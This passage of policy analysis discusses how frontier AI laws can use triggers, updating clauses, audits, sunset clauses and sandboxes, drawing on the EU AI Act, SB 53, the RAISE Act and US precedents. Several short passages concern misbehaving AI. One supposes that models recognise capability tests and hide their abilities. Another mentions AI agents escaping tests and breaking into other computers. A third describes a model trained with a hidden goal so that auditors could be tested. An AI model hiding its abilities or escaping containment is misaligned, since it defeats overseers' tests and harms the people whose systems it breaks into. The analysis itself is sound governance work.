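Auditors themselves have criticised the lack of rules. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, calls it a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. Both sell audits and would probably gain from formal accreditation, but their argument is sound, because a company that can choose any auditor and any scope has a reason to choose an easy audit.

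### Preparation for a law, or a substitute?

There is some evidence that the Accord could lead to legislation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) also describes it as leaving room for a federal law. Six large customers could help create the audit profession that the FRONTIER Act needs before its strictest duty can begin. Companies that already have auditors would also find it harder to argue that compulsory audits are unworkable.

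Voluntary safety frameworks became law in this way, but legislators and critics could read them, compare them and copy the best parts. The White House timetable, by contrast, does not commit the companies to publishing their audits. If the reports stay with the companies and their boards, legislators will learn that audits took place but not whether the auditors found anything.

The politics in September suggested that the Accord was serving more as a substitute for legislation. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposed. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made earlier congressional AI proposals obsolete and that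 consensus was "elusive". This does not prove that the Accord stopped a bill, because Congress had failed to pass frontier AI laws long before the companies signed it.

Better evidence should be available in early 2027, when outsiders will be able to see whether the six companies name their auditors, say what those auditors may examine and publish at least a summary of the findings. If a company misses a deadline or an auditor finds a serious fault, the administration's response will show whether a morally binding promise has any consequences. The companies' lobbying will also be informative, because a company that voluntarily pays for an outside audit but opposes a law requiring one probably wants to be able to stop the audits.

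If Congress preempted state audit laws, the terms would show most clearly whether the Accord was a step towards law. If the same act made audits compulsory, the Accord would have been such a step, or at least no obstacle. If Congress displaced Illinois's audit requirement but left the Accord voluntary, the companies would have fewer legal duties than before they signed.

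## Laws with triggers and laws that update themselves

Legislators can agree on a strict duty before anyone knows whether it is needed, as long as it takes effect only when a condition written into the law, called a trigger, is met. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the strictest audits would begin only after officials had licensed an organisation to carry them out. Triggers help with the power problem because legislators win the political fight early. Updating clauses help with the information problem by letting someone change a rule later without a new statute. For example, a law might set a limit and let an agency move it as the technology changes.

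A legislature that writes a trigger into a law has to guess in advance what the warning will look like. A clause that lets someone update the law later avoids the need to guess, but it has no effect unless that person uses the power.

### If-then commitments

AI companies used triggers before legislators did. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky called them if-then commitments. A company commits to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delaying the model if those protections are not ready. Most safety frameworks are collections of such commitments.

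Even a sceptic who thinks no model will develop the ability can accept such a commitment, expecting it to impose almost no burden. But the burden will be that small only if the test for the ability rarely gives false alarms.

A company that makes a voluntary commitment decides for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold, but a court needs a threshold that outsiders can check. The company can also revise a promise it cannot keep, as Anthropic did after concluding that it could not reach the highest security standard alone. If the promise were law, the company would have to stop work, break the law or persuade legislators to amend it. If the required protection does not exist yet, the law amounts to a ban, perhaps one that legislators did not intend.

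California took a middle course with SB 53, which requires large developers to describe their own danger thresholds and protections in their frameworks and lets the state seek a penalty if they do not comply. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, according to the California Legislature's text. A company can therefore weaken an if-then commitment if it discloses the change, but it cannot quietly ignore one that is still in its framework.

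### What a trigger can measure

SB 53 also includes useful criteria for judging triggers. When state officials review the law's definitions, they must consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will cover it, how complicated it is to find out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

| Trigger | Who measures it | Known before training? | How a company could avoid it | How fast it dates |
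|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, from its own records | Roughly | Stay just under the limit, or leave some computing out of the count | Quickly |
| Spending or revenue | Accountants | Usually | Split the company, or book the spending as something else | Slowly |
| Tested ability | The developer or outside testers | No | Test weakly or not at all | Quickly, because tests go out of date |
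| Incident | The developer first, then officials | No | Avoid looking for incidents, or play them down | Slowly |

Compute and money best meet California's criteria, but neither measures danger. Tested ability comes closer, but it can't be measured before the model exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that dangerous abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. They also warn that developers would have a reason not to investigate a danger if finding it brought new duties. Anthropic's old pause commitment created the same incentive.

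An incident is the most convincing evidence, but it comes later than the other kinds. Suppose a 2025 law had required outside audits of containment once an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into someone else's computers. The escapes in the summer of 2026 would have brought that duty into force without another vote. Such a trigger suits dangers that begin with small accidents, but it is nearly useless when the first incident might be a pandemic.

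Companies can also delay an incident trigger by being slow to decide that an incident has happened. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), limits this by starting its 72-hour reporting deadline once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In New York, as in California, an incident requires only a report, and stricter duties would need a new law.

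### Better models without bigger training runs

A compute threshold is a trigger set at a certain amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It works best if larger training runs are the main source of new abilities. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why that once seemed a safe assumption. Researchers could roughly predict a model's performance from the amount of data and computing power used in pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. Only a few companies could afford the largest runs, and regulators could follow their plans by tracking chips and energy.

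Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 weakened this assumption, because neither the AI Act nor SB 53 counts the computing power a model uses while answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, a much smaller version, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly below the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 1047. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects. Developers can also run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold.

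Even the computing used in training is hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed runs or the generation of artificial training data. A model that keeps learning after release might never finish training. Their most awkward case is a developer that uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then trains an equally powerful successor below the threshold. SB 53 counts later training, but its definition does not mention failed runs or artificial data. If states answer these questions differently, a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

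Caputo suggested in early 2025 that pretraining might be reaching its limits because good text was running out. But larger training runs still improve models, so a compute threshold remains a reasonable way to find models worth examining. It is much less reliable for showing that models below it are safe.

### What happens when the test is wrong

Testing directly for dangerous abilities would avoid these problems, but tests make mistakes. In a hypothetical example, companies release 20 frontier models a year, two of which are dangerous. A test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others.

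On average, the test flags 1.6 dangerous models and 1.8 harmless ones each year. Only 47 per cent of the flags are right, because harmless models are nine times as common as dangerous ones. The test also misses an average of two dangerous models every five years.

These error rates may be acceptable if a flagged model only has to go through another month of testing, but they are harder to defend if a flag leads to a ban. They are also a problem for the sceptic who accepted the if-then commitment because it would impose no burden, since the test flags two of the 20 models every year even if none are dangerous.

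A second test with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but legislators would have to choose which kind of mistake to reduce. If the law restricts a model only when both tests flag it, wrong restrictions fall from 1.8 a year to 0.18, but the tests catch only 1.28 of the two dangerous models on average. If one flag is enough, the tests catch 1.92, but the law restricts 3.42 harmless models.

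Now suppose that some models recognise the test and hide what they can do, so that it detects only half of the dangerous ones. One dangerous model a year then passes, and only one flag in 2.8 is correct. The second test also becomes less useful, because a model that recognises one test may well recognise the other.

Officials might not notice the change, because the total number of flags falls only from 3.4 to 2.8 a year, which could look like chance or progress in safety. A statute that fixes one test may therefore fail unnoticed. Incident reports and outside investigations can reveal that dangerous models are passing, though perhaps only after one has done harm.

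### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a trigger based on the company. In their sample wording, a law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, on research and development of broadly capable AI. (Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office.)

They compare AI with finance, in which products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. American regulators therefore supervise many financial institutions as whole organizations. Drug regulators mainly approve individual products, which suits drugs better because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

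Regulating the company would cover dangers that do not come from any one model. A spy might steal a secret training method, an employee might sabotage the safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent reckless decisions. Legislators would also not have to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. The company could report regularly on new abilities in anything it was training, storing or using, and report major decisions in between.

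Companies might try to avoid the limit by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law can already treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. SB 53 similarly counts affiliates' revenue. Deciding which spending counts may be harder, because the sample wording refers to research aimed at reasoning comparable to a typical human's, and a company could describe part of that work as ordinary product development.

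A trigger based only on spending would also cover laboratories that sell almost nothing, which the revenue tests in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude. Apart from its revenue test, SB 53 is close to a mixed design that Ball and Ramakrishnan consider sensible, in which training a large model triggers duties for the whole company.

The proposal is weakest if dangerous abilities spread to small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this, though they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. The best downloadable models are about three months behind the best closed ones, so the problem could arise soon after a large company first discovers a danger. Company size is a good trigger for duties to report and manage risks, but it will not help officials control a dangerous model that anyone can download.

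### The AI Act's movable threshold

The AI Act combines a compute threshold with a judgement about abilities. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the category with the strictest duties for such models. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer can contest this by showing that the model's abilities do not present a systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model trained with less compute in the category, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. It would have to do this to include a model like DeepSeek's V3, which fell below the threshold.

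This arrangement is better than a fixed limit because the number mainly determines who has the burden of proof. Above the threshold, the developer must show that the model does not belong in the category, and below it the Commission must show that it does. CERRE (2025), a think tank that studies regulation, still criticises the reliance on a single quantity as a departure from the Act's original technological neutrality. Caputo expects the number to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only clear line in the article.

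The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. Under the procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, the Commission consults national experts and adopts a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months or take the power away from the Commission.

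The procedure is quick by the standards of European legislation, but the Commission has been slow to use it. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments that September on plans to update the threshold. An internal note listed a review among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The threshold in the Commission's published text is still 10²⁵. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3, a training run of that size would cost less than $20 million in rented computing power.

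An outdated threshold wastes officials' time as well as companies' money. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that would evaluate models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began. Each ordinary model the threshold catches leaves them less time for the most dangerous ones.

Guidance can change faster. The Commission uses a separate, lower compute figure to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission raised this figure tenfold, from 10²² to 10²³ operations, between the draft and final versions of its 2025 guidelines. Neither the Parliament nor the Council had to approve the change. But guidelines only explain how the Commission interprets the law, and a court can disagree.

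### California and New York keep the decision

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed this power while trying to satisfy the bill's opponents, and told the Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations instead, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They also dropped a requirement for annual outside audits starting in 2030. The committee had explained in an earlier analysis of the bill that the delay would give the auditing industry time to grow.

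The yearly review that survived does little more than require the department to give advice, which the legislature can ignore. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider any federal definition and align its advice with it where this suits the law's purposes.

New York's law takes effect on the same day, with the same compute and revenue limits as California's. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to carry out the law and add reporting or publication requirements. The law doesn't expressly let the office change the limits, although from 2028 the office must include any recommended amendments in a yearly report. The office can therefore require more of companies already covered, but probably can't extend the law to others.

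Both states also rely on standards written elsewhere. A developer must explain in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards, so its practices can improve without an amendment to the law. The states can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it also violates state law. If the federal rule later becomes too weak, the state agency must withdraw its acceptance, which is a sensible safeguard because the state would otherwise be adopting the federal rule's flaws.

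None of the updating clauses in the AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act has yet changed a threshold. It is too early to expect a change in California or New York, but the European Commission had the power to make one and plenty of warning. An updating clause is therefore not enough to keep a law up to date.

### How much can Congress delegate?

An American federal law would raise further questions about who may change it. Congress can give an agency power to make rules, but the Supreme Court requires Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Laws usually pass this test easily. In June 2025 the Court rejected a challenge on this ground to a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. An instruction to keep a compute threshold aimed at models capable of catastrophic harm would probably be specific enough.

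The Court has been stricter about unclear grants of power. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Court ended this practice in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and told judges to interpret statutes themselves. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it had already required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic and political importance. An order withdrawing a model used by millions of businesses might be such a decision.

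Suppose Congress required audits of "frontier models" without defining the term, and the Commerce Department later decided that the term covered small reasoning models. Before 2024, a court would have upheld any reasonable reading. Now a judge has to find the best reading, years after Congress chose the words and perhaps with little knowledge of AI. But in *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court recognised that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion, for instance to define a term. If the statute let the department set and change the threshold for a frontier model by rule, a court would mainly check that the department stayed within that power and gave good reasons.

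The end of *Chevron* deference is therefore a stronger reason to write updating clauses explicitly than to avoid them. It makes vague wording a poor substitute for an updating clause. It has no direct effect on SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because state courts apply their own rules when reviewing state agencies.

Private standards are harder to adopt automatically. When a federal agency incorporates an outside standard into a regulation, it can adopt only a particular edition and must act again to adopt a later one. This rule prevents a private committee from changing federal law, but it removes much of the speed that makes outside standards attractive.

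### Who gains from an update?

Firms also need to know the rules before they commit money. A developer may plan a training run many months ahead, and a threshold that changes halfway through could impose duties it had not prepared for. This is an argument for the fixed dates that European legislators chose for the AI Act's high-risk rules, instead of the trigger the European Commission had proposed. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the technical standards may not be ready by then.

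Companies and governments also have a reason to lobby over how a law is updated. Few voters will notice if a threshold moves from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, but it matters to every company with a model between the two figures. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that France and Germany had pressed the Commission to raise its threshold, partly to ease the burden on their own firms. Bengio, who has no such interest, also supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. The same amendment can be both good safety policy and a favour to national industry, so outsiders need to see the reasons for it.

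The Parliament and the Council can object to a delegated act, but they cannot amend it, and they have nothing to object to if the Commission does not act. Legislators could address such inaction by replacing "when necessary" with a yearly deadline. The Commission would then have to publish a decision and its evidence even if it left the threshold unchanged.

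## Temporary laws: sunsets, review dates and sandboxes

A law with a sunset clause lapses unless legislators renew it, so the clause, unlike an updating clause, takes effect even if nobody acts. Opponents of an ordinary law need a majority to repeal it, but under a sunset clause the supporters need a new majority to keep the law, and opponents only have to block or delay the renewal vote.

Temporary laws are an old idea. The US Constitution lets Congress fund an army for no more than two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton argued that this would make legislators regularly reconsider whether to keep one and vote on the question in public.

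### Four kinds of provisional rule

| Device | How it works | If legislators do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | A law, or part of it, has an end date | The law lapses |
| Compulsory review | Officials must study the law and report by a set date | The law continues |
| Experimental law | A new rule applies for a limited time to some people or places and not others | The trial ends and the old rule returns |
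| Sandbox | A regulator supervises a few companies and relaxes some rules for them, or gives them special guidance | The companies go back to the ordinary rules |

The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás recommends sunset clauses for technologies that change so quickly that rules soon become obsolete. In *The Innovation State* (2015), she also proposes experimental regulations and "sunrise clauses". A sunrise clause sets legal limits, such as safety measures, for a risky technology before it arrives. In other cases, Ranchordás would delay even temporary rules until regulators know more about the product.

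She wants regulators who are unsure which rules are best to favour innovation, but she does not extend this to doubts about risks to public health or safety. The main doubts about frontier AI concern such risks, so her work supports light rules less strongly for frontier models than for home rentals or taxi apps.

### Gersen's case for temporary laws

In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) separates the political effort of passing a law from the effort of defending it afterwards. A temporary law is usually easier to pass, and while it lasts its opponents have little reason to spend money on repealing it. But its supporters have to win again when it expires. A sunset clause mainly moves work to later legislators, and Gersen concludes that neither temporary nor permanent laws clearly take less effort overall.

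Legislators deciding whether to renew a temporary law will know more than those who passed it. Gersen compares this with venture capital, in which investors fund a start-up in instalments so that they can stop if it does badly. A second vote is most useful when the first decision was probably wrong. If the first decision was right, voting again adds work and gives opponents an easy chance to end a good law.

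Gersen thinks temporary laws are particularly useful after a frightening event. People often overestimate a new danger, but they may also have underestimated it beforehand. A temporary law lets legislators respond at once without setting up permanent agencies in a panic. Gersen therefore favours temporary laws as the normal response to newly recognised risks, and the risks of frontier AI fit that description well.

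He also expected sunsets to make lobbyists more honest, since legislators can punish a misleading claim when the lobbyist returns, but his own test case contradicted this. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers told Congress that private companies could insure natural disasters but not terrorism. They said little about their own campaigns for federal help with earthquakes and hurricanes. Congress passed a three-year insurance programme in 2002, after the private market had begun to recover.

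### What happens when the date arrives

Gersen had no comprehensive figures on how often temporary laws lapse, continue or become permanent. His examples point in every direction.

| Law | First term | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sedition Act, 1798 | Under 3 years | It lapsed in 1801 |
| Bankruptcy Act, 1800 | 5 years | Congress repealed it after 3 |
| Assault weapons ban, 1994 | 10 years | It lapsed in 2004 |
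| Some powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | About 4 years | Congress renewed most of them in 2006 |
| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, 2002 | 3 years | Congress renewed it with changes and a new end date |

These cases are prominent, so they are a poor guide to the average, but they do show that Congress doesn't always renew temporary laws.

It is harder to establish whether legislators use what they have learned. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little effect on hiring. From 1976, about half the states passed laws that required periodic reviews of government agencies, but enthusiasm soon faded because the reviews took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar (2011) is more sceptical than Gersen and argues that sunsets do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

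*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* gives another reason why evidence may matter less than Gersen hoped. In its model, renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would return if the temporary one lapsed. They may renew a poor law because the permanent policy is worse, or let a good one lapse because they are content with the permanent policy.

### The internet tax ban

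In October 1998 Congress barred states and local governments for three years from introducing taxes on internet access or taxes that singled out online commerce. It wanted to keep a patchwork of unpredictable local taxes from holding back the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption*.

Congress extended its temporary ban on taxing internet access eight times, according to Taxgirl's *Congress Makes Internet Access Tax Ban Permanent* (2016). One extension, in December 2015, lasted 11 days (Congressional Research Service, *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*, 2015). The ban became permanent in February 2016 as part of a trade law.

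Congress did order studies. The 1998 Act set up a 19-member commission to study the taxation of electronic commerce. The commission reported in 2000, but its main tax proposals had only a simple majority, short of the two thirds the Act required for a formal recommendation. The 2004 extension also called for a study, with findings to go to congressional committees (The Tax Adviser, 2015).

That study had an unusual advantage because states that already taxed internet access could keep their taxes, which let researchers compare them with the rest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2006 that the taxes had no statistically significant effect, at the usual 5 per cent level, on whether households bought broadband, though it found weaker evidence of an effect. After months of hearings, Congress extended the ban for seven years.

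The evidence didn't justify the ban, but it didn't prove the ban useless either, because the study could have missed a small effect. Legislators can also want low taxes for other reasons. But by 2016 internet access was an ordinary household service, and the original argument about protecting a young industry no longer applied. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should End, Not Extend, the Ban on State and Local Taxation* had argued that states should decide for themselves. Congress instead made the states that still taxed internet access give up those taxes by mid-2020, which also ended the comparison.

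### The spaceflight learning period

In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from regulating the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft, with a few exceptions. Companies must warn passengers in writing about the risks and tell them that the government has not certified the vehicle. The FAA can propose safety rules if a design or practice kills or seriously injures someone on board, or comes close to doing so. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) explains that this "learning period" was meant to last eight years. Congress has extended it several times, most recently to January 2028.

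The early extensions were reasonable because so few people were flying that regulators had little experience to learn from, as SpaceNews reported. GAO counted one American commercial operation with people aboard in 2019, one in 2020 and twelve in 2023. When flights are rare, a deadline set in years may arrive before regulators have learned much.

Even now, there have been too few suborbital flights to tell whether they are fairly safe or extremely dangerous. The Congressional Research Service found one catastrophic failure in 36 flights, a 2014 test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo in which a crew member died. If the true risk were one in 100 per flight, there would be a 30 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 36 flights. If it were one in ten, there would still be an 11 per cent chance of no more than one.

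In 2015 Congress asked for reports on the commercial spaceflight industry's voluntary standards and for measures of its readiness for regulation. The FAA produced a list of indicators in 2017 but set no targets. The independent review that Congress had ordered, *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (Ligor, Miller and colleagues, 2023), found that many of the indicators were too vague to measure. It also could not assess individual companies' safety practices, because the companies treated them as trade secrets.

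Ligor and colleagues did not find that the ban had helped the industry develop standards, and they recommended letting it expire and giving the FAA more resources. The FAA also thought the ban should end, and suggested that the lack of rules might have slowed work on standards. Companies disagreed. A SpaceX executive warned that premature rules could "risk freezing the industry at an early stage", and an industry advisory committee said it could be decades before the industry was ready. In December 2024 Congress extended the ban by three years without asking for any new reports.

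After twenty years, the companies could fly people into space, but the government still could not say what evidence would end the learning period. The ban is easier to defend for spaceflight than a similar one would be for frontier AI, because space passengers accept the risk in writing, while people harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack never consented to it.

### Reviews in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has no general sunset clause. It requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. The Commission must also evaluate parts of the law by August 2028 and the whole law by August 2029.

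The high-risk rules have been postponed, so if the 2029 date holds, evaluators will have 20 months of experience with stand-alone high-risk systems instead of the three years legislators originally planned. For AI built into products such as lifts, they will have 12 months instead of two years. Compliance costs come early and benefits such as avoided accidents take longer to appear, so an evaluation this early may make the rules look worse than they are.

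A review also leaves the law in force if legislators ignore the report. That is safer than letting the law lapse when it protects people from serious harm, but it puts little pressure on legislators to respond.

### What AI sandboxes have reported

*Experimental lawmaking in the EU* (Ranchordás, 2021) describes sandboxes as existing mainly to support businesses that are trying something new. Under the AI Act, every member state must have at least one for AI. A company in the sandbox that follows the regulator's guidance in good faith cannot be fined, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. The regulator must write a report on what was learned from each trial, but can publish it only if the company agrees.

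Spain started its sandbox early, choosing 12 high-risk systems for a pilot in April 2025. That December its AI agency published 16 guides to help other companies comply with the EU AI Act. Utah's AI office made its first agreement with a company developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers, and its work on the subject led to a 2025 state law that restricts how such chatbots use personal data and advertise. Officials learned something practical from both sandboxes, but no one compared the supervised products with others, so the results don't show whether they were safer.

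Evidence from finance has the same weakness. The economist Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that companies that entered Britain's financial sandbox raised about 15 per cent more capital over the next two years than similar companies outside it. The extra capital benefited the companies, but the finding does not show what happened to their customers.

In the journal Law and Method (2021), Ranchordás argues that regulators should borrow methods from field experiments, which could produce better evidence. These methods will be difficult to apply to frontier AI because there are so few developers. Suppose a law requires audits at five of ten companies, chosen at random, and two companies later have serious incidents, neither of which was audited. Even if audits were useless, both incidents would fall in the unaudited group 22 per cent of the time.

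Planting faults in models for auditors to find would produce more evidence from the same number of companies. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, and a fourth with only ordinary access failed. A government could test auditors this way before making an audit requirement permanent.

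### Senator Cruz's sandbox bill

In September 2025 Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies ask the White House science office for waivers from federal rules. A waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it up to four times, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations*. The programme would end after 12 years, according to Legisletter's *S. 2750*. In February 2026 the bill was still a proposal.

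The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* says the sandbox bill would help legislators shape future policy, and points to Utah and to more than fifty countries with financial sandboxes. Congress would receive regular reports on how often agencies waived or modified rules, according to Akin's *Chair Cruz Introduces “Sandbox” Bill/AI Framework*. Those figures would show which rules companies dislike, but Congress would also need to know how the public fared when a rule was waived to judge whether the rule was useful.

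The bill could also entrench the exemptions it was supposed to test, because after ten years a company will have built its business around the waiver and will fight to keep it. And since a sandbox can only relax existing rules and Congress has passed no frontier AI law, legislators would learn more from the bill about older rules, such as those on medical devices, than about safety frameworks or audits.

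### The trouble with expiry dates

Every renewal gives lobbyists another chance to influence the law. Gersen points out that a temporary law is worth less to them than a permanent one, so they should be willing to pay less for it, but smaller groups can then afford to lobby too. The total effect is unclear, and which side has to win the renewal matters more. The industry has to persuade Congress to extend an expiring ban on regulation, as internet and spaceflight companies did repeatedly. Supporters of an expiring safety duty have to win the vote too, often against richer opponents.

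Companies may also invest too little in complying with a rule that could soon disappear. Suppose an audit law requires detailed records. A company can build a record-keeping system for $20 million and run it for $1 million a year, or pay contractors $6 million a year. Over three years the contractors are cheaper, at $18 million against $23 million. Over ten years the system is cheaper, at $30 million against $60 million. In a three-year trial, the duty would therefore appear to cost $6 million a year, twice the average annual cost under a law that lasted ten years.

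Gersen considers this a serious problem for laws meant to show how companies behave. He thinks temporary laws work better when the missing information comes from outside, such as scientific research. Some good habits may still survive, since *After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can affect compliance even after it expires.

Laws can also lapse when hardly anyone wants them to. The internet tax ban expired in November 2003, and Congress took 13 months to revive it. A law that protected American companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed on 30 September 2025, as the government shut down. Congress restored it about six weeks later. A similar gap in an AI incident-reporting law could leave officials without records when they need them.

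### A provisional AI law that could teach something

The calculation in which a sunset clause made it better to legislate at once assumed that legislators would renew a good law and drop a bad one. To have a reasonable chance of doing so, they need to settle four things when they pass the law.

A temporary law needs a review question that can be answered with evidence. Asking whether the industry was ready didn't work for spaceflight because nobody had defined readiness. For a temporary audit law, legislators could ask how many serious faults auditors find that developers had missed, how much the audits cost, and how long they delay releases.

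It also needs data and a legal right to collect them. Companies would have to report audit findings, costs and incidents to an agency in a standard form, with protection for trade secrets. Collection should start before the audits do, to provide a baseline. The sunset period also has to start at the right time. If the FRONTIER Act became law in January 2027 and its strictest assessments began in July 2028, a three-year sunset counted from enactment would leave only 18 months of experience with them.

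Someone independent has to evaluate the results, because auditors would gain from renewal, developers might gain from a lapse, and the agency running the programme would be judging its own work. Congress could assign the evaluation to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), set aside money for it from the start, and make it due a year before the law expires.

Whether a law lapses or continues by default should depend on which mistake would be worse. A licensing rule could reasonably lapse if legislators don't renew it, because a bad one could block useful models for years. Incident reporting should continue unless legislators repeal it, since no one can later recover records that companies never made. Audits fall in between, and a law could let them continue for one extra year if the evaluation is favourable and Congress has not yet voted. Legislators should also check which rules or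 powers return when a law lapses. Under the June 2026 federal draft, for example, states would have regained their powers after three years, which would have given companies a reason to negotiate a new federal law.
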